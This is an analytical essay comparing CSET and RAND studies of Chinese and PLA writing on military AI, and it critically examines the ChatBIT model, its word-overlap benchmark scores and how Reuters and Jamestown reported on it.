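Bresnick searched the titles and abstracts of CNKI articles from 2020 to 2022, removed the irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 in full. The study focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, defense industry authors 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 gave no affiliation or came from elsewhere.

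National Defense Technology supplied nine of the 59, more than any other journal. Military Digest (军事文摘) was second with five, and the Journal of NUDT was not among the most frequent titles. NUDT was the most common author affiliation, with a count of 14, more than twice the next institution's.

At least four of the nine articles carry the same date, 30 August 2021, so they come from a single issue. They include the articles on autonomous weapons and on the limits of AI by Niu and Wang and by Xue and Fang. The journal may therefore rank first in the count partly because of one issue with an AI theme.

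The authors' main concerns were these:

- **Trust.** Soldiers may not trust advice from a system that cannot explain it. The authors also worried that AI was unpredictable, that people might lose control of it, and that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs.
- **Data.** China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data was still on paper.
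- **Testing.** Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and the PLA lacks common standards for them.
- **Escalation.** Most of the authors cited thought that AI and similar technologies could make war between major powers more likely, by encouraging arms races and preemptive strikes and making crises harder to control.

Bresnick cites Han Hongtao's 2022 National Defense Technology article on AI in nuclear forces, along with another article, for the danger of using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command or early-warning systems. Despite such fears, the authors generally wanted China to develop military AI. Most thought the United States was ahead.

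Bresnick cautions that PLA authors may not know about the latest projects or may not be free to discuss them, that self-censorship may have softened some articles, and that the state may have removed others. Bresnick also makes no claim about the authors' influence and leaves out non-technical obstacles, such as a shortage of skilled people.

Some of Bresnick's methods could exaggerate the concern. Because authors may avoid open criticism, Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA is weak in it. That is often reasonable, but an engineer who recommends 5G for drones may just be promoting their own field. Some worries may also have come from abroad. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that Chinese analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks that escalate into conventional war, and that an author who did may have been repeating an American argument.

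The 59 articles also cannot show how common such worries are, because Bresnick chose them for discussing obstacles. They make up 45% of the 130, but that share depends on the search terms. The articles do clearly show that Chinese defense specialists, including some in the PLA, express serious doubts about military AI in print. This is the study's central finding, and it needs much less support than a claim about how common those doubts are.

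### RAND's review of kill chains and logistics

For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They gradually built a list of 16 journals and also reviewed publications by faculty at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. The list includes the *Journal of NUDT* but not *National Defense Technology*.

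The references do not quite match the list. They include three articles from National Defense Technology, on training talented personnel, detection by unmanned aircraft and spacecraft, and organizing knowledge about the battlefield, but only two from the Journal of NUDT, on recognizing objects in space and planning missile trajectories. The only source for research on predicting the intent of unmanned systems is a 2022 patent, which predates the review period. These mismatches do not undermine the main findings, but the list is only a rough guide to what RAND read.

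Much of the research aims to speed up the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Wang and colleagues divide it into four areas:

1. using AI in individual steps, such as detecting, classifying and tracking targets
2. combining information from land, sea, air, space and other domains
3. coordinating many machines, especially drone swarms
4. moving and processing the data that the other three require

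An article in PLA Daily by two authors from an air defense brigade describes how the steps might fit together. The force would issue a list of targets in real time instead of choosing the weapon in advance. Software would compare the available weapons and the damage each was likely to do, and then assign the strikes.

In logistics, PLA units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers proposed using it to predict equipment failures and direct deliveries. One article suggested that humanoid robots could carry supplies and repair equipment at the front, but acknowledged unsolved problems with power, movement and reliability.

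The evidence that units actually use AI is stronger for logistics than for combat. RAND found reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. The paper does cite a Chinese television report from January 2026, after the review period, in which NUDT researchers tested a system that let one operator control more than 200 drones. The test does not show that combat units have the system.

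Wang and colleagues also found concerns about scarce data, officers who do not understand AI, hidden backdoors and false outputs, but little about escalation, AI acting outside human control, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They offer three possible explanations: PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave them to civilian experts. The RAND team could not tell which is right.

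One of RAND's own sources is a partial exception. In a September 2024 PLA Daily article, Shi Haiming of NUDT and two co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" readier to use force abroad, which is a concern about escalation, though one aimed at the United States. RAND also goes further than its evidence when it suggests that the omissions reveal "potential PLA blind spots", since two of its three explanations would not involve a blind spot.

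RAND acknowledges several limits in the paper's appendix. Many of the journals do not offer full texts online, so the researchers sometimes had only an abstract or a summary. The articles were too recent for citations to show which ones mattered, and academic research may differ from PLA practice. RAND explains how it chose the journals but not how it checked each author's employer. This matters because the list includes general AI journals as well as those run by PLA organizations.

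### How much could the choice of articles explain?

The two studies' choices of journals and keywords could explain much of the difference between them. This is an inference, as neither study tested it.

CSET searched for seven pairs of terms. Six combined "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and the seventh was "weapon" with "artificial intelligence". An article with "strategic stability" in its abstract is very likely to discuss escalation. The search also covered journals of international relations and law, where such subjects are common.

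RAND's list consists almost entirely of journals on engineering, computing and military technology. Someone writing about how to plan a missile's trajectory has little reason to discuss whether the missile might start a war. RAND left National Defense Technology off the list, and so gave less attention to a journal that had printed articles on nuclear forces and arms control. Relying on abstracts probably also led RAND to miss discussion of risks, because authors tend to put their results in the abstract and leave their doubts for the body of the article.

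A third study supports this explanation. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 articles from CNKI with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. It found that most urged China to act quickly and that caution was "rarely reflected". It used the same database as CSET, and its longer period includes the years CSET covered, so the different result is probably due partly to the search terms. But the comparison is imperfect, since an author can call for faster progress and list obstacles in the same article, as many in Bresnick's study did.

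| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues | *The US Factor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 130, of which 59 on obstacles | More than 100, including news | 140 |
| Period | 2020–2022 | January 2024–July 2025 | 1988–2022 |
| Selection | Keywords on AI, weapons and deterrence | 16 journals, plus news searches | "Intelligent" and "military" in the title |
| Concern about risk | Widespread, including escalation | Mostly technical, little on escalation | Rare |

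Views may also have changed between 2022 and 2024, or censorship may have become stricter. CSET also set out to find obstacles, while RAND mainly asked what the PLA was working on. Repeating CSET's search for 2024 and 2025 and reading the full texts would help distinguish between these explanations.

Zeng Zilin's 2020 article in National Defense Technology was one of Bresnick's main sources. RAND cites a December 2024 article, co-written by someone with the same name, which argued that AI might change the fog of war without removing it. If they are the same person, at least one of the earlier skeptics was still publishing doubts.

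### ChatBIT, from abstract to headline

ChatBIT was an attempt to make a language model answer military questions more reliably. According to the abstract of Zhang and colleagues' article in issue 3 of 2024, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune (further train for a particular purpose) LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta. They then compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model.

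ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures in the abstract:

| Measure | What it compares with the reference answer | ChatBIT's lead |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words, with a penalty for answers that are too short | 2.39 points |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 points |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighboring words | 2.26 points |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order | 1.59 points |

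These scores measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. A simple form of ROUGE-1 is:

ROUGE-1 = words shared with the reference answer ÷ words in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer is "The ship carries twelve missiles." The wrong answer "The ship carries twenty missiles" shares four of the five words and scores 80%. The correct answer "It has twelve missiles aboard" shares only two and scores 40%.

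Training on military dialogues could raise ChatBIT's scores simply by teaching it to write in the expected style, so the scores alone do not prove the abstract's conclusion that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. The abstract also gives only the differences between the models' scores, and a two-point lead means more when both scores are low than when both are high.

Two accounts made the article widely known on 1 November 2024. Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024). The two are not fully independent, since Reuters quoted Cheung as an expert.

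| | Abstract | Reuters | Jamestown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 13B in an early version | A 13B model "based on Llama 2" |
| Developers | Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and the Academy of Military Sciences | The same institutions | The Academy of Military Sciences |
| "90 percent of GPT-4" | Not mentioned | Applied to unnamed models that ChatBIT beat | Applied to Vicuna |
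| Readiness for use | Not mentioned | Unknown whether it was in service | Authors consider it ready |

The model was almost certainly based on the first generation of Llama, which Meta released in February 2023, five months before Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang wrote "Llama 2" but gave the February date, and Cheung wrote that the model was based on Llama 2 but cited Meta's paper on the first generation. Other copies of the Reuters story differ on the version. The Japan Times has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* has "an earlier Llama 13B", which fits the abstract. SiliconANGLE (2024) also wrote that the model came from the first release.

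The confusion may have come from a separate paper, discussed in both accounts, in which researchers at a Chinese aircraft manufacturer did use Llama 2. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) still named Llama 2 as ChatBIT's base model in July 2025. The correction makes ChatBIT less impressive, because its actual base model was already about 16 months old when the article appeared in June 2024.

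Three of the six authors, including the first, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably explain the "BIT" in the project's name. One worked at Minzu University and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. None was from NUDT, which only published the journal. Reuters named all the institutions, but Cheung credited the Academy alone. The Academy's involvement does link the project to the PLA, but the work was joint, and the abstract lists a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

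**The 90 percent figure.** Reuters reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Cheung's account shows that the figure referred to Vicuna. Reuters overstated Vicuna's ability, since its developers had claimed about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4. ChatBIT's higher word-overlap score on military questions also does not show that it is more than 90% as good as GPT-4. Establishing that would require testing both models on the same tasks.

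According to Reuters, the researchers did not specify whether ChatBIT was in service. They described planning, training and command decisions as uses to explore in the future. Cheung reported that they considered it ready for answering military questions, analyzing situations and supporting operations. He also described two examples from the article in which ChatBIT gave better answers than Vicuna, but two examples chosen by a model's developers are weak evidence of how it would perform in use. By 2025, Acen was describing ChatBIT as a tool for "battlefield intelligence", although the article is about open-source intelligence, which uses information anyone can obtain.

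The Reuters story is correct on its main point, that researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences helped adapt an American model for military use and published the result. The article does not show that the PLA had a powerful or working system.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the records were for fine-tuning a model that had already been trained on about a trillion tokens.

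Nover reported in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta also dismissed the importance of a "single, and outdated" model. The company had an interest in playing down the story, but the model was old. Meta opened Llama to American military contractors a few days later, and Fortune (2024) noted the awkward timing.

### Access to the full texts

Foreign researchers may now find it harder to check such claims. On 1 April 2023, two days after the date of Bresnick's CNKI data, CNKI suspended many foreign institutions' access to some of its databases, including dissertations and conference papers, but journals were largely unaffected. Neither CSET nor RAND describes CNKI's current rules for foreign users, which may also vary by subscription.

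RAND's paper provides the most recent evidence of what analysts can access. Its links, most of which the researchers checked in September 2025, lead mainly to journal websites and other Chinese databases, and many of the journals had no full text online. For National Defense Technology, open index records give the abstract, the authors' employers and sometimes the funding. The Journal of NUDT is free to read in full. Analysts without a subscription can therefore study the engineering in detail but may have only abstracts for the policy articles, where doubts about military AI are more likely to appear.
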